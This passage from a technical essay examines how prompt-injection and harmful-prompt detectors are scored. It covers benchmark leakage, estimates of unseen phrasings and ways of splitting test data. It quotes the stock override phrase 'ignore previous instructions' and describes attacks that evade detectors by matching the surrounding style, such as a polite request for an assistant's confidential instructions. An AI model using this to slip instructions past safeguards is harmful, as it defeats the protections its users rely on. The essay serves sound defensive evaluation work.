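4. It compares each window's numbers *p* with the next window's numbers *q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence: ½ Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> log(*q*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>), where *m*<sub>i</sub> is the average of *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub>. The result is zero when the two windows have identical profiles.
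5. It flags the document if the largest divergence exceeds a threshold.

The detector skips texts of fewer than 100 tokens because its features are unreliable in short samples. It doesn't search for attack phrases, but its author still chooses the features and the threshold, and can fit both to known cases.

Munirathinam reports results as F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

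F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 equals 1 only when precision and recall are both perfect, and it is 0 when the detector catches nothing. Munirathinam reports an F1 of 1.000 for detector d027 on the project's own synthetic benchmark, but d027 scored 0.000 on 50 new documents.

The score of 1.000 came from a synthetic benchmark of 80 documents, which a program assembled from templates. Fifty were clean. Each of the other 30 paired one of six kinds of document, such as a financial report or a team email, with one of five blatant hidden instructions. Munirathinam describes the 1.000 as the score of d027 in isolation, but the results table has no run of d027 by itself on this benchmark. The score belongs to d027 together with 26 older detectors, which had already caught 24 of the 30 attacks without it and with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.889.

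So d027 must have fired on the six remaining attacks, and it may also have fired on some or all of the others. Since the combination raised no false alarms, d027's own F1 was between 0.33 and 1.000. Each hidden instruction appeared in six documents, and Munirathinam links the six extra detections to an instruction in capital letters. The whole improvement in F1 from 0.889 to 1.000 probably comes from one instruction pasted into six documents.

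Scores on the synthetic benchmark also didn't separate d027 from another new detector, d028, which compares word sequences with known attacks. Adding either one brought F1 to 1.000. The two did differ on deepset, a public collection of prompts, where the older detectors caught 1 of 60 attacks. With d028 they caught 14, and with d027 they still caught 1. Adding d027 changed no result on any of the five public datasets, mostly because their texts were too short for it.

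Munirathinam acknowledges knowing what the new detectors measure when building this benchmark. An instruction in capital letters in the middle of calm business prose produces exactly the jump in style that d027 computes. Munirathinam also tuned the threshold on similar text, which made the detector better suited to this benchmark.

The 0.000 came from a test on new emails, meeting notes, wiki pages, incident reports and specifications, again made from templates. Thirty of these documents contained a hidden instruction, which Munirathinam this time wrote in the same businesslike tone as the text around it. One is a polite request to see the assistant's confidential instructions so that an auditor can check the configuration.

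The detector d027 flagged only 2 of the 50 documents, and both were clean. They were wiki pages in which ordinary prose follows a bulleted list, so the detector had found real changes of style unrelated to an attack.

Munirathinam says the new set was written without knowledge of d027's threshold. That may be true of the exact number, but a style detector can't find an instruction that matches the surrounding style, so a score near zero was likely however carefully the threshold was set. The first benchmark favoured d027 and the second put it at a disadvantage, so neither shows how it would do on hidden instructions in general. A better test would use instructions from people who don't know how the detector works, inserted into documents that other people wrote.

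Both benchmarks include a run of the same combined system, which uses d027, d028 and the older detectors with a trained classifier switched off, so this comparison is fairer than the one for d027. Recall fell from 30 of 30 to 22 of 30 (0.733), and all eight misses belonged to two of the five types of attack. False alarms rose from 0 of 50 clean documents to 2 of 20, and F1 fell from 1.000 to 0.815.

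Munirathinam takes this as partial support for combining detectors that work in different ways, since the others still caught most attacks when d027 failed. However, d027 caught none of the 22 attacks, and the system's two false alarms were probably the same two wiki pages. If so, removing d027 would eliminate the false alarms on these documents without changing recall. The paper doesn't give a score for the older detectors alone on the new documents, so it is unclear how much d028 contributed.

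### Separating tuning from a change of target

The recall of prompt-shield's older detectors depended heavily on the test text. They caught 978 of 1,000 emails (98%) from LLMail-Inject, a public collection of attack emails, but only 1 of 60 deepset attacks (under 2%). Most of the emails contained explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, which the rules covered, while most of the deepset attacks used other wording. Munirathinam, who reports both figures, used the same rules and settings for both runs, although the gap alone might suggest heavy tuning.

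The size of a fall is therefore not a reliable sign of its cause. Both falls to zero involved a large change of target, so they are weak evidence about the effect of tuning. Kwon's result is better evidence, despite the small test sets, because the task, the author and the intended difficulty stayed the same while the cases changed. In the table, "familiar" cases are those that shaped the rules or that the author made to suit the rules.

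| Rules | Recall on familiar cases | Recall on new cases | What else changed | Likely cause of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon's list with forty added terms | 92% | 14% (2 of 14) | Little, though Kwon may have avoided the added terms | Mostly tuning |
| Maiorano's first version | 100% (7 of 7 rules, on their own keywords) | 0% (0 of 50) | Jailbreak phrases gave way to plain harmful requests | Narrow wording or change of target: not separable |
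| Maiorano's second version, in the log system | 30% (15 of 50) | 14% (7 of 50) | The new prompts covered more topics | Tuning or change of target: not separable |
| Munirathinam's d027 alone | Between 20% and 100% | 0% (0 of 30) | The hidden instructions no longer differed in style | Mostly change of target |
| Munirathinam's combined system | 100% (30 of 30) | 73% (22 of 30) | Blatant instructions gave way to inconspicuous ones | Tuning or change of target: not separable |

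## Why do some word lists carry over to new text, and do trained classifiers do better?

Kwon's list of hedges and attributions caught few new phrasings, even after forty additions. The same tool's negation list caught most negations in text from fields Kwon hadn't written it for. The main difference is that English has more ways to hedge or attribute a claim than to negate one.

### Closed and open classes

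A closed class has few members and seldom gains new ones. English negates with "not", "no", "never" and a few other words, so an author can list nearly all of them. An open class has no complete list. People can hedge with "might be", "my sense is", "don't quote me on this" or a phrase that no list contains. Kwon sorted the tool's checks into closed and open before testing them on outside text, and predicted that only the closed-class lists would carry over.

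The test used 105,596 sentences from biomedical papers, encyclopedia articles and news, in which other researchers had marked the relevant words for their own purposes. Kwon searched part of the documents for missing terms, under the rule described earlier (at least ten new matches, at least 60% of them correct), and scored the lists on the rest.

| What the list detects | Class | Recall before the search | Recall after | Precision after | F1 after |
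|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Closed | 88% | 94% | 89% | 0.91 |
| Conditions ("if X") | Closed | – | 67% | 61% | 0.64 |
| Hedges | Open | 47% | 66% | 89% | 0.76 |
| Attributions | Open | 42% | 49% | 91% | 0.63 |

For negation, the search found only three new terms that qualified, and they removed half of the list's misses. The same search removed about a third of the misses for hedges and an eighth for attributions. Most of the remaining misses were phrases too rare or too ambiguous to qualify, and such phrases make up a large share of the text in an open class.

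Recall before the search better measures how well a list carries over to new text, because the added terms came from the same collections as the test sentences. Before the search, recall was 88% for negation and under 50% for both open classes, so the contrast is just as strong as it is after the search.

The list for conditions shows that a closed class doesn't guarantee a good classifier. No new term qualified, so missing vocabulary was probably not the main problem. The listed words also have other uses. For example, "if" can mean "whether", and "subject to change" states no condition. Kwon raised precision from 55% to 61% by narrowing three terms. A harm classifier has the same difficulty with "virus", which also has harmless uses.

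Kwon's evidence covers four properties in one language, and only three of the four clearly fit the prediction. It also concerns explicit negation words, but a sentence can deny something with "fail to", "lack" or an antonym, and the negation list catches none of these. The 94% recall is for words the annotators marked, so recall on all denials would be lower.

### Which harmful text is nearer to closed?

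Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's regular expressions, without the newer detectors, on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks that had played no part in writing the rules. The rules caught 63% overall, but recall varied greatly with the type of attack:

- about 99% for data exfiltration, where the attack tries to send private data elsewhere;
- about 92% for explicit overrides, such as "ignore previous instructions";
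- about 37% for subtle indirect injection, where a document contains an instruction that reads like an ordinary task.

Munirathinam describes a ceiling of 35% to 45% for pattern matching on subtle attacks. Individual results range from 11.7% to 75.4%, so the figure is better read as a rough average for these benchmarks than as a fixed limit.

Exfiltration is probably close to a closed class because the data has to go somewhere. The text usually contains a web address or an account identifier, even if the writer changes everything else. But the rules may also reach 99% recall because they are broad, and the comparison tested for false alarms on only eight benign prompts. On AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for AI agents with harmless counterparts, the same rules flagged 44 of 176 harmful requests and 56 of 176 harmless ones. The low recall is expected because AgentHarm doesn't test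 for injection, but the 32% false-positive rate suggests that some of the patterns match a good deal of ordinary administrative language.

The result for explicit overrides reflects the benchmarks more than the attack. Munirathinam generated the 200 attacks in one benchmark from five templates, and the override templates repeat a stock phrase. On deepset, where most attacks paraphrase the stock phrases, the same rules caught 1 of 60. This class is open because people can tell a model to disregard its instructions in many ways, even though much published attack text uses the same few words.

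Harmful text draws on a more limited set of phrases when something other than the writer's taste determines the wording. Requests about a particular drug or piece of malware often use its name. People forward chain letters unchanged. A single language model tends to refuse in a few stock phrases, so a refusal list made for one model can work well on that model's later answers and badly on another's.

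Text that is harmful because of its purpose is nearer to open. A request for a scam letter needs a false story and a way to get money, but neither requires particular words. The same is true of requests for harassment or for manipulating a relative. Parts of such requests may be closed. For example, a list of gift cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrencies might cover most ways to send money. But honest letters mention these too, so the classifier would still have to tell which text was fraudulent.

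### Estimating how much wording is still unseen

An author can estimate from a set of harmful cases how open a class is. Take each of the *n* cases in turn and check whether its phrasing occurs in any of the others. If it doesn't, a list of exact phrases built from the other *n* − 1 cases would have missed it. The share of cases that fail this check therefore estimates the chance that the next case will also use a new phrasing:

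chance of an unseen phrasing ≈ *s* / *n*,

where *s* is the number of phrasings that occur exactly once.

The Good–Turing estimate, which *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, uses the share of cases whose type appears only once to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new type. Biologists use it to estimate how likely a new sample is to contain a genetic variant they haven't yet observed. Suppose 35 of 50 harmful cases each have a phrasing that no other case shares. The chance that the next harmful case uses an unseen phrasing is about 35 / 50 = 70%. A list of every phrasing in the set therefore has 100% recall on those 50 cases but should catch only about 30% of new ones.

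The formula follows from two expected values. Let *p*<sub>j</sub> be the probability that a harmful case uses phrasing *j*. The next case uses that phrasing with probability *p*<sub>j</sub>, and the phrasing is absent from the first *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. The expected chance of an unseen phrasing is therefore

Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n</sup>.

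Phrasing *j* occurs exactly once with probability *n* *p*<sub>j</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. Adding these up gives the expected value of *s*, and dividing by *n* leaves

Σ *p*<sub>j</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>j</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>.

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate is exactly right for a list built from *n* − 1 cases and slightly too high for one built from *n*. With 50 cases, the excess is less than one percentage point.

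Chance affects the estimate more than this bias does. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 / *n*. For 50 cases, taking the square root gives a typical error of at most about 11 percentage points, so the 30% in the example could easily be 20% or 40%.

**The sampling assumption.** The derivation requires the cases to be independent random draws from the same stream of text the classifier will process later, and most batteries don't meet this requirement. If the author removed similar prompts to make the battery varied, nearly every phrasing occurs only once and the estimate of recall is too low. If a program made the cases from templates, phrasings repeat and the estimate is too high. In Munirathinam's synthetic benchmark, each of five hidden instructions appeared in six documents. No instruction occurred only once, so the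 formula gives a 0% chance of an unseen one, which is correct only for more documents from the same program.

Before counting phrasings, the author must also decide when two are the same. Few scam requests match word for word, but many may share a phrase such as "won a lottery". The author should count whatever unit the list will match.

A count of zero is weak evidence that a class is closed. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that unseen items have zero probability, and notes that the ratio of the estimate to the true value need not approach 1 without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. An estimate of 70% is still useful with an error of ten points, but an estimate of 0% with an error of even three points doesn't show whether the list is complete.

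**Adding more phrases.** A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimator, predicts how many new phrasings another batch will bring. For a second batch as large as the first, it is

*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> − …,

where *s*<sub>k</sub> is the number of phrasings seen exactly *k* times. Suppose that in the example six phrasings occur twice and one occurs three times, which accounts for the other 15 cases. The prediction is 35 − 6 + 1 = 30 new phrasings in the next 50 cases. An author who patched every miss in the first batch would face almost as much work in the second. The estimator becomes unstable for batches larger than the original sample, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes, so it can't show how long the patching would go on.

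**Patched batteries.** The same count can be used to estimate how much the patches discussed earlier would help on new text. In that example, general rules caught 35 of 100 harmful cases and the author patched the other 65. Suppose 40 of the 65 each needed a phrase that catches no other case, while the remaining 25 share phrases with one another. The patches would then catch a share *p* of about 25 / 65, or 38%, of the new cases that the general rules miss, which raises the estimate of recall on new text from 35% to 60%. This estimate holds only if the author could have taken each shared phrase from any one of the cases it catches. A rule that joins several unrelated phrases in one long regular expression should count as several phrases.

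### Where a trained model does better

If people can word a scam request in endless ways, an obvious fix is to replace the word list with a model that has learned from examples. Kwon tested something close to this on the two open classes. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read one sentence at a time, classified whether the sentence contained a hedge or an attribution, and quoted the words that led to its answer. A program discarded any answer whose quoted words weren't in the sentence.

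On 200 held-out sentences for each property, the model raised recall from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attributions. Precision stayed within two points of the list's. The experiment covered no closed classes, so it did not fully test Kwon's argument that a model is worthwhile only for open ones. The argument still seems plausible for negation, where a model could add at most six points to the list's recall.

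The gain on single sentences didn't carry over to the whole tool. When Kwon let the model flag stored notes that the lists had not flagged, recall reached 93% on the invented hard cases. On real notes labelled by a person, recall stayed the same and precision fell by 7 points, because all three of the model's extra flags were wrong. Three flags are too few to judge the model, but they give reason to doubt the 93%.

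Corll reports a much larger advantage for training. The 75 hand-written patterns for prompt injection had a recall of 14.1%, while a trained classifier caught 238 of 248 attacks, or 96.0%. But the classifier also flagged 31 of 276 benign texts, so its precision was 88.5%, compared with 99.2% for the patterns.

Corll presents the figures for the patterns as results on the same 524 cases, but the reported precision of 99.2% isn't possible on those cases. A recall of 14.1% on 248 attacks means 35 correct flags, which give a precision of 100% with no false alarms or 97.2% with one. Corll may have run the patterns on a larger collection, in which case some of the 82-point gap could come from the choice of cases. Prompt-shield's recall changed by more than 82 points between two collections.

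The trained classifier also had an advantage over the third detector, Prompt Guard 2, because Corll trained it on 5,000 texts covering the same languages and attack types as the test cases. Corll used Prompt Guard 2, a small neural classifier from Meta, without further training. It caught only 44.4% of the attacks, although it is the more complex model. Corll made sure that no text appeared in both the training and test data, but two texts made from the same template could still be split between them. The 96.0% result is good evidence about new text of the kinds in the training data, but weaker evidence about other kinds.

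This trained classifier also works somewhat like a word list. It looks for up to 15,000 fragments of three to five characters and adds up the learned weights of those it finds. A reworded attack can still contain enough suspicious fragments to be flagged, whereas a phrase rule matches only its exact phrase. But benign text can contain these fragments too. On 2,386 security documents chosen to be difficult, many of which quote or discuss attacks, the classifier's false-positive rate was 51.9%, compared with 21.3% for Prompt Guard 2.

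### Trained models can also depend on familiar wording

Guardrail models are language models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The best overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones, a gap of 57.2 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points.

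Accuracy counts harmful and benign prompts together, and the two sets had very different mixes. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that passes almost everything therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts, which makes it possible to calculate recall on each set to within a few points:

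| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did perform worse on new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap in accuracy comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts, and there is no clear sign that its recall fell. The finding that every model did much worse on new prompts is therefore too strong for recall.

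The cause of Qwen3Guard's fall is uncertain. The model may have seen the public prompts in training, which would be like writing rules with phrases copied from the battery. The new prompts may also be harder, because Young wrote them to be subtler, presenting harmful requests as business or research questions, while many public prompts state the harm openly. Young acknowledges that the results can't separate these explanations. Granite-Guardian's steady recall is some evidence that the new prompts aren't harder for every model, but the model also wrongly blocked about a quarter of benign prompts, so it may flag a lot of text, harmful or not.

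In a more controlled set of experiments, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. The hope is that these numbers reflect meaning as well as wording. The probes' accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets but fell below 50% on harmful prompts from other datasets. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, with most scores above 95%, so a classifier could score highly there without detecting meaning.

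To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts as benign. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests in a different sentence form, the probe labelled 96.0% correctly. The probe had apparently learned how instructions in the harmful dataset were phrased. Single words also affected the probes, which falsely flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

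These errors resemble those of a phrase list, although nobody wrote a rule. The harmful and benign training prompts came from different datasets, and any difference between the datasets helped the probe score well. Held-out prompts from the same datasets had the same differences, so they couldn't expose the fault.

The language models themselves did much better than the probes when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful. Three models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in two benign and two harmful datasets. That supports using a language model directly, as Kwon did, instead of a probe. But all four datasets are public, so the models may have been trained on them, and the comparison left out the altered prompts and the safe prompts with alarming words, on which the probes had done worst.

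## What must be kept apart for a test to count as held out?

A rule writer who never reads a test case can still fit rules to it by reading another case with the same wording. Whoever divides a battery into tuning and test cases must therefore hide the test cases and also decide what the two sets may not share. The options range from identical texts to any texts written in the same period.

| Kept on one side | Leak this stops | Leak this lets through |
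|---|---|---|
| Single cases (random rows) | Scoring a rule on the exact text it came from, if the battery has no duplicates | Paraphrases and other near copies |
| Families | Scoring a rule on paraphrases of the prompt it came from | Stock wording that one template puts into many families |
| Templates | Rules that match the fixed part of a template | A dataset's habits of format, topic and phrasing |
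| Whole datasets | Rules that recognise a dataset | Texts that occur in two datasets, and datasets built in the same way |
| Authors | The rule writer's own idea of how harmful text sounds | Well-known phrases that every author uses |
| Time periods | Copying from any text that didn't exist when the rules were finished | Old texts that people reuse later |

The order from weak to strong is only rough, because one author may contribute to several datasets, and a dataset published this year may contain prompts from years ago.

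How much separation a test needs depends on the claim it supports. If a company filters messages from one contact form, a test on families of past messages that the rule writer hasn't read gives a fair estimate, because future messages will come from the same form. A test on another dataset might give too low an estimate. A claim about scam requests in general needs a test on at least one dataset that the rule writer hasn't read.

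### Random rows and families

Suppose a battery holds 40 harmful seed prompts in five versions each, 200 cases in all, and the author divides them at random into a tuning half and a test half of 100. Take any case in the test half. Its four siblings are among the other 199 cases, 99 of which are also in the test half. The probability that all four siblings are there too is

(99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.059.

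About 94% of test cases have at least one sibling in the tuning half, and the average test case has two. Only about one of the 40 families is entirely in the test half.

A sibling inflates the score only if a rule copied from it also matches the test case. Suppose the author copies one phrase from every tuning case into the rule list. Each phrase matches any given sibling with probability *q*, independently of the others, and never matches anything outside its family. A test case with *K* siblings on the tuning side goes unflagged with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Averaging over the possible values of *K* gives a recall on the test half of about 48% if *q* is 30%, and about 69% if *q* is 50%. The same list has a recall of zero on requests from any new family.

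If the author instead assigns whole families, 20 to tuning and 20 to testing, no test case shares a family with a tuning case and the list scores 0%, which is correct. The 100 test cases come from only 20 families, so the score is less certain than one from 100 unrelated cases.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) is a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. Its main part has 35,000 cases, many of them paraphrases by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Before splitting the benchmark into training, validation and test sets, Shire and Kim grouped the paraphrases and other descendants of each source prompt so that they all went into the same set.

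Shire and Kim also scored some keyword rules and regular expressions. They had written these beforehand and didn't adjust them, so the test wording didn't inflate their recall. On the test set, everything the rules flagged was an attack, but recall was only 3.5%. About 29% of the benchmark's attacks are explicit orders to disregard earlier instructions. The rules had patterns for such orders, but with recall this low, they probably missed most of them too. On a separate set of 1,472 benign prompts, chosen because they resemble attacks, the rules flagged 337, or 23%. Shire and Kim included the rules as a lower bound, and a more careful author could no doubt write better ones.

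### Finding the families

Grouping is easy when the battery records which prompt each paraphrase came from. Cases collected from public sources seldom come with such a record, so someone has to find the near copies by comparing texts. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, describe one method in a vendor's report on its own detector for prompt injection and jailbreaks. They tested the detector on 12,111 cases from 16 public benchmarks and grouped near copies as follows:

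1. Cut each text into overlapping fragments of five characters.
2. Define the similarity of two texts as the number of fragments they share divided by the number of different fragments in both together (the Jaccard similarity).
3. Condense each text's fragments into a short signature, using a method called MinHash that tends to give similar texts matching signatures. Looking up matching signatures avoids comparing all 73 million pairs.
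4. Put texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more in one group. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together.

A similarity threshold of 0.8 can miss close variants of short prompts. If "customer" becomes "recipient" in "Write a text saying a parcel is held until the customer pays postage", the two versions share 52 of 77 fragments, a similarity of 0.68. They would normally count as unrelated, yet the phrase rule "parcel is held" matches both. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrase escapes their grouping, call it "a diagnostic, not a guarantee", and plan to add comparisons based on meaning. For a phrase list, it may work better to group cases that share a distinctive phrase, because a rule copied from one case can match any other case containing the same phrase. The list's author would have to ignore common phrases, or most of the battery could end up in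 one group.

A hash function can then assign each group to the tuning set or the test set. It turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. For example, a group could go in the test set if the hash of its identifier is even. Nobody decides where easy or hard groups go, anyone can repeat the division, and a new version of an old prompt automatically goes in the same set as the rest of its group. But if a new text links a tuning group to a test group, the combined group belongs in the tuning set, because the rule writer may already have read part of it.

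Goehausen and Sousa compare two ways of dividing the same data for five-fold cross-validation, which scores each of five parts with a model trained on the other four. One assigns single cases to the parts at random, and the other assigns whole groups. Everything else stays the same, so the difference in F1 estimates how much the near copies add to the score. An earlier version of the test also let the mix of harmful and benign cases vary between parts, which made the difference harder to interpret.

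The design is good, but the headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the split by individual cases, where near copies can inflate the score most. Every prompt in these data counts as its own parent, so the grouped split depends entirely on shared fragments. A small difference in score between the two splits would show that near copies added little, but paraphrases could still have added a lot, because they may not share fragments.

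One of Goehausen and Sousa's other checks can't detect leakage. They shuffled the labels, scored the detector's existing predictions against them, and took the chance-level result as confirmation that nothing had leaked. But a detector that had memorised the whole test set would also have scored at chance, because randomly shuffled labels have no connection with any set of predictions.

### Templates

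Keeping families apart doesn't help when many of them share wording from the same template. If 50 scam requests for different products all begin "Write a persuasive message that", an author may treat them as 50 families, but a rule for "persuasive message" matches all of them. Everything made from one template should go on the same side of the split between tuning and test data.

Training and test sets can be hard to keep apart when a language model writes cases for both, as *PIDS-Bench* shows. No family appears in both sets, but GPT-4o-mini produced 801 of the 2,070 test attacks by paraphrasing real ones, and about a third of the training set in a similar way. The best detector Shire and Kim trained reached an F1 of 0.997 on these template-derived test cases and 0.983 on the rest. They attribute the difference to the more uniform wording of generated text and treat the lower figure as the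 main result.

That is sensible, but the wording may explain only about half of the difference, because F1 rises with the share of attacks, and attacks make up 86% of the template-derived cases and 43% of the others. A detector with 99% recall and a 1.2% false-positive rate on both groups would have an F1 of about 0.994 on the template-derived cases and 0.987 on the others.

### Whole datasets

The most detailed evidence on separating datasets comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which covers 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin used three methods to test probe classifiers like those in *False Sense of Security*: five-fold cross-validation on all the data, the official test splits that six of the datasets provide, and leave-one-dataset-out. For leave-one-dataset-out, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the excluded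 dataset, and repeated this for each dataset.

The main measure was AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

- 0.996 in cross-validation;
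- 0.997 on the official test splits;
- 0.912 with the tested dataset left out of training.

The probe ranked about 0.4% of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation, and 8.8% on a dataset it had not been trained on. This gap did not show up on the official test splits, because their prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On three other language models, cross-validation overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

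The loss was very uneven across the six datasets with official test splits:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, official test split | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (business emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
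| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Accuracy on Mosscap is recall, because all its prompts are malicious, and it fell by 20 points. On Enron, where all emails are benign, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

A classifier can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from instead of detecting harm. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so anything that identifies a prompt as coming from one of these also reveals its label. For example, every prompt from LLMail-Inject, the collection of attack emails, has the headings "Subject:" and "Body:". A classifier that learns to flag this format will do well on other prompts from the same collection without detecting an attack in any of them. To test how easily the datasets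 can be told apart, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the source of each prompt. It was right for 89.1% of prompts using the same activations as the main probe, and for 96.6% using features extracted from a nearby layer.

This shows that a probe could take the shortcut, but not how much of the 8.4-point gap the shortcut explains. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcut causes the gap. Removing 14 suspicious features changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. There was also a gap of 12.5 points in accuracy on the five datasets with a real mix of labels. Part of the loss may come from unfamiliarity, since leaving out Mosscap also removes nearly every example of password extraction. Whatever the cause, someone who wants to know how a classifier will do on text from elsewhere needs the lower score.

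Two datasets can be so alike that leaving out only one changes little. Fomin merged Mosscap with a small dataset called Gandalf because both put the same instructions before every prompt, so the results cover 17 datasets instead of 18. Fomin kept AdvBench and HarmBench, the collections that Maiorano used, as separate datasets. Accuracy on the two together was 71.1% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time but 44.6% when Fomin left out both, so the first figure partly reflects what the probe had learned from the other collection.

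Copies shared between datasets can also leak test data into training. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation doesn't eliminate this leakage, because a text that occurs in two datasets stays in the training data when only one of them is left out. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, but mistakenly writes that leave-one-dataset-out eliminates the resulting leakage. All the duplicates were benign, so they can't have raised recall, but they may have made the false-positive rate look lower than it is.

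The separate results for AdvBench and HarmBench also help to explain why Maiorano's rules had only about half the recall on HarmBench that they had on AdvBench. Fomin's probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, and in each case it had not trained on the benchmark being tested. HarmBench therefore seems to be harder even without tuning, so it is more likely that much of the drop in Maiorano's recall came from a change of target rather than from tuning. This evidence is only indirect, because a probe and a word list may miss different prompts.

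### Leaving out a dataset when people write the rules

The size of Fomin's gap doesn't carry over to hand-written rules. A phrase list can't use weaker signals when the wording changes, so its gap could easily be larger, as it was for prompt-shield's older rules.

The shortcut carries over, especially when a program mines phrases from the battery. If only the harmful cases are formatted as emails, the program will turn "Subject:" into a rule. A person would probably reject that rule, but might well accept a phrase that one dataset's writers happen to favor. A simple check is to count the datasets in which each rule catches anything. A rule that catches cases in only one dataset is suspect, although it may just cover a topic that the others lack.

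The repeated testing is harder to copy. Fomin could train a new probe for each dataset left out, but a person who has read all the datasets can't forget one and write the list again. Instead, a program or language model can generate a new list for each dataset left out, without access to that dataset, or the list's author can leave one or more datasets unread and test on them at the end.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several trained classifiers and also wrote a library of weighted rules, with patterns for attempts to override instructions or impersonate the system's operator. They kept three outside test sets out of feature design, model fitting, model selection and the choice of thresholds. For hand-written rules, keeping test sets out of feature design matters most, because that is when an author reads examples and decides which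 words to look for.

### Authors and time periods

If one person writes both the rules and the test, the test reflects the same idea of what harmful text looks like, even when no wording is copied. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bloom*, separated the authors when they tested the safety filters of an exercise-coaching app. The filters are prompted language models, not word rules, and they check the messages of the app's AI coach for five kinds of harm, such as advice that could cause injury. The researchers used three sets, each half harmful and half safe:

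- a training set of 100 cases, which they wrote themselves and included in the filters' prompts as examples;
- a validation set of 400 cases, which they made by giving the training cases to a language model as a starting point;
- a test set of 100 cases by ten outside researchers.

Accuracy was 92% on the validation set and 85% on the test set, which outsiders wrote. Recall was 96% on both, so the drop came mainly from more false alarms. The test score is the better estimate because the validation cases were in effect derived from the examples in the prompts. Jörke and colleagues later found errors in the test labels, and correcting them raised test accuracy to 91%. The change of writers would then have lowered accuracy by only one point. But if they looked for errors mainly where the filters and the labels disagreed, the corrections would tend to favour the filters, so the true figure may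 be somewhat lower.

*PIDS-Bench* shows more clearly what testing on other people's prompts can reveal, this time about false alarms. Shire and Kim tested detectors on 600 benign prompts about security topics that they wrote themselves and 872 that they selected from public collections. They then retrained the detectors with extra benign examples in the style of their own prompts. False alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts they had written but mostly remained on the public ones. If they had tested only on their own prompts, the retraining would have appeared to solve the problem.

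Separating by time means finishing the rules on a known date and testing them on text written afterwards. Nobody can copy from text that doesn't exist yet, so this guards even against leaks the author doesn't know about. This is especially useful when a language model writes the rules, because the model may have read a public test set during training. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that modern language models have been trained on some of the public prompt-injection datasets, and list as future work a test on attacks newer than the models' training data.

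The relevant date for a text is when it was written, not when the dataset was published. People reuse scam scripts for years, so the author still has to remove near copies of older cases from the test. If the claim is about next month's messages, however, the test should include reused texts in their natural proportion, because those messages will include them too.

### The order of steps

These separations work only if the author makes them before writing the rules:

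1. Group all the cases, harmful and benign, by parent prompt, template and near-duplicate text. Any paraphrase made later joins its parent's group.
2. Split the groups between a tuning side and a test side. Put at least one whole dataset on the test side and, if possible, add cases by outside writers.
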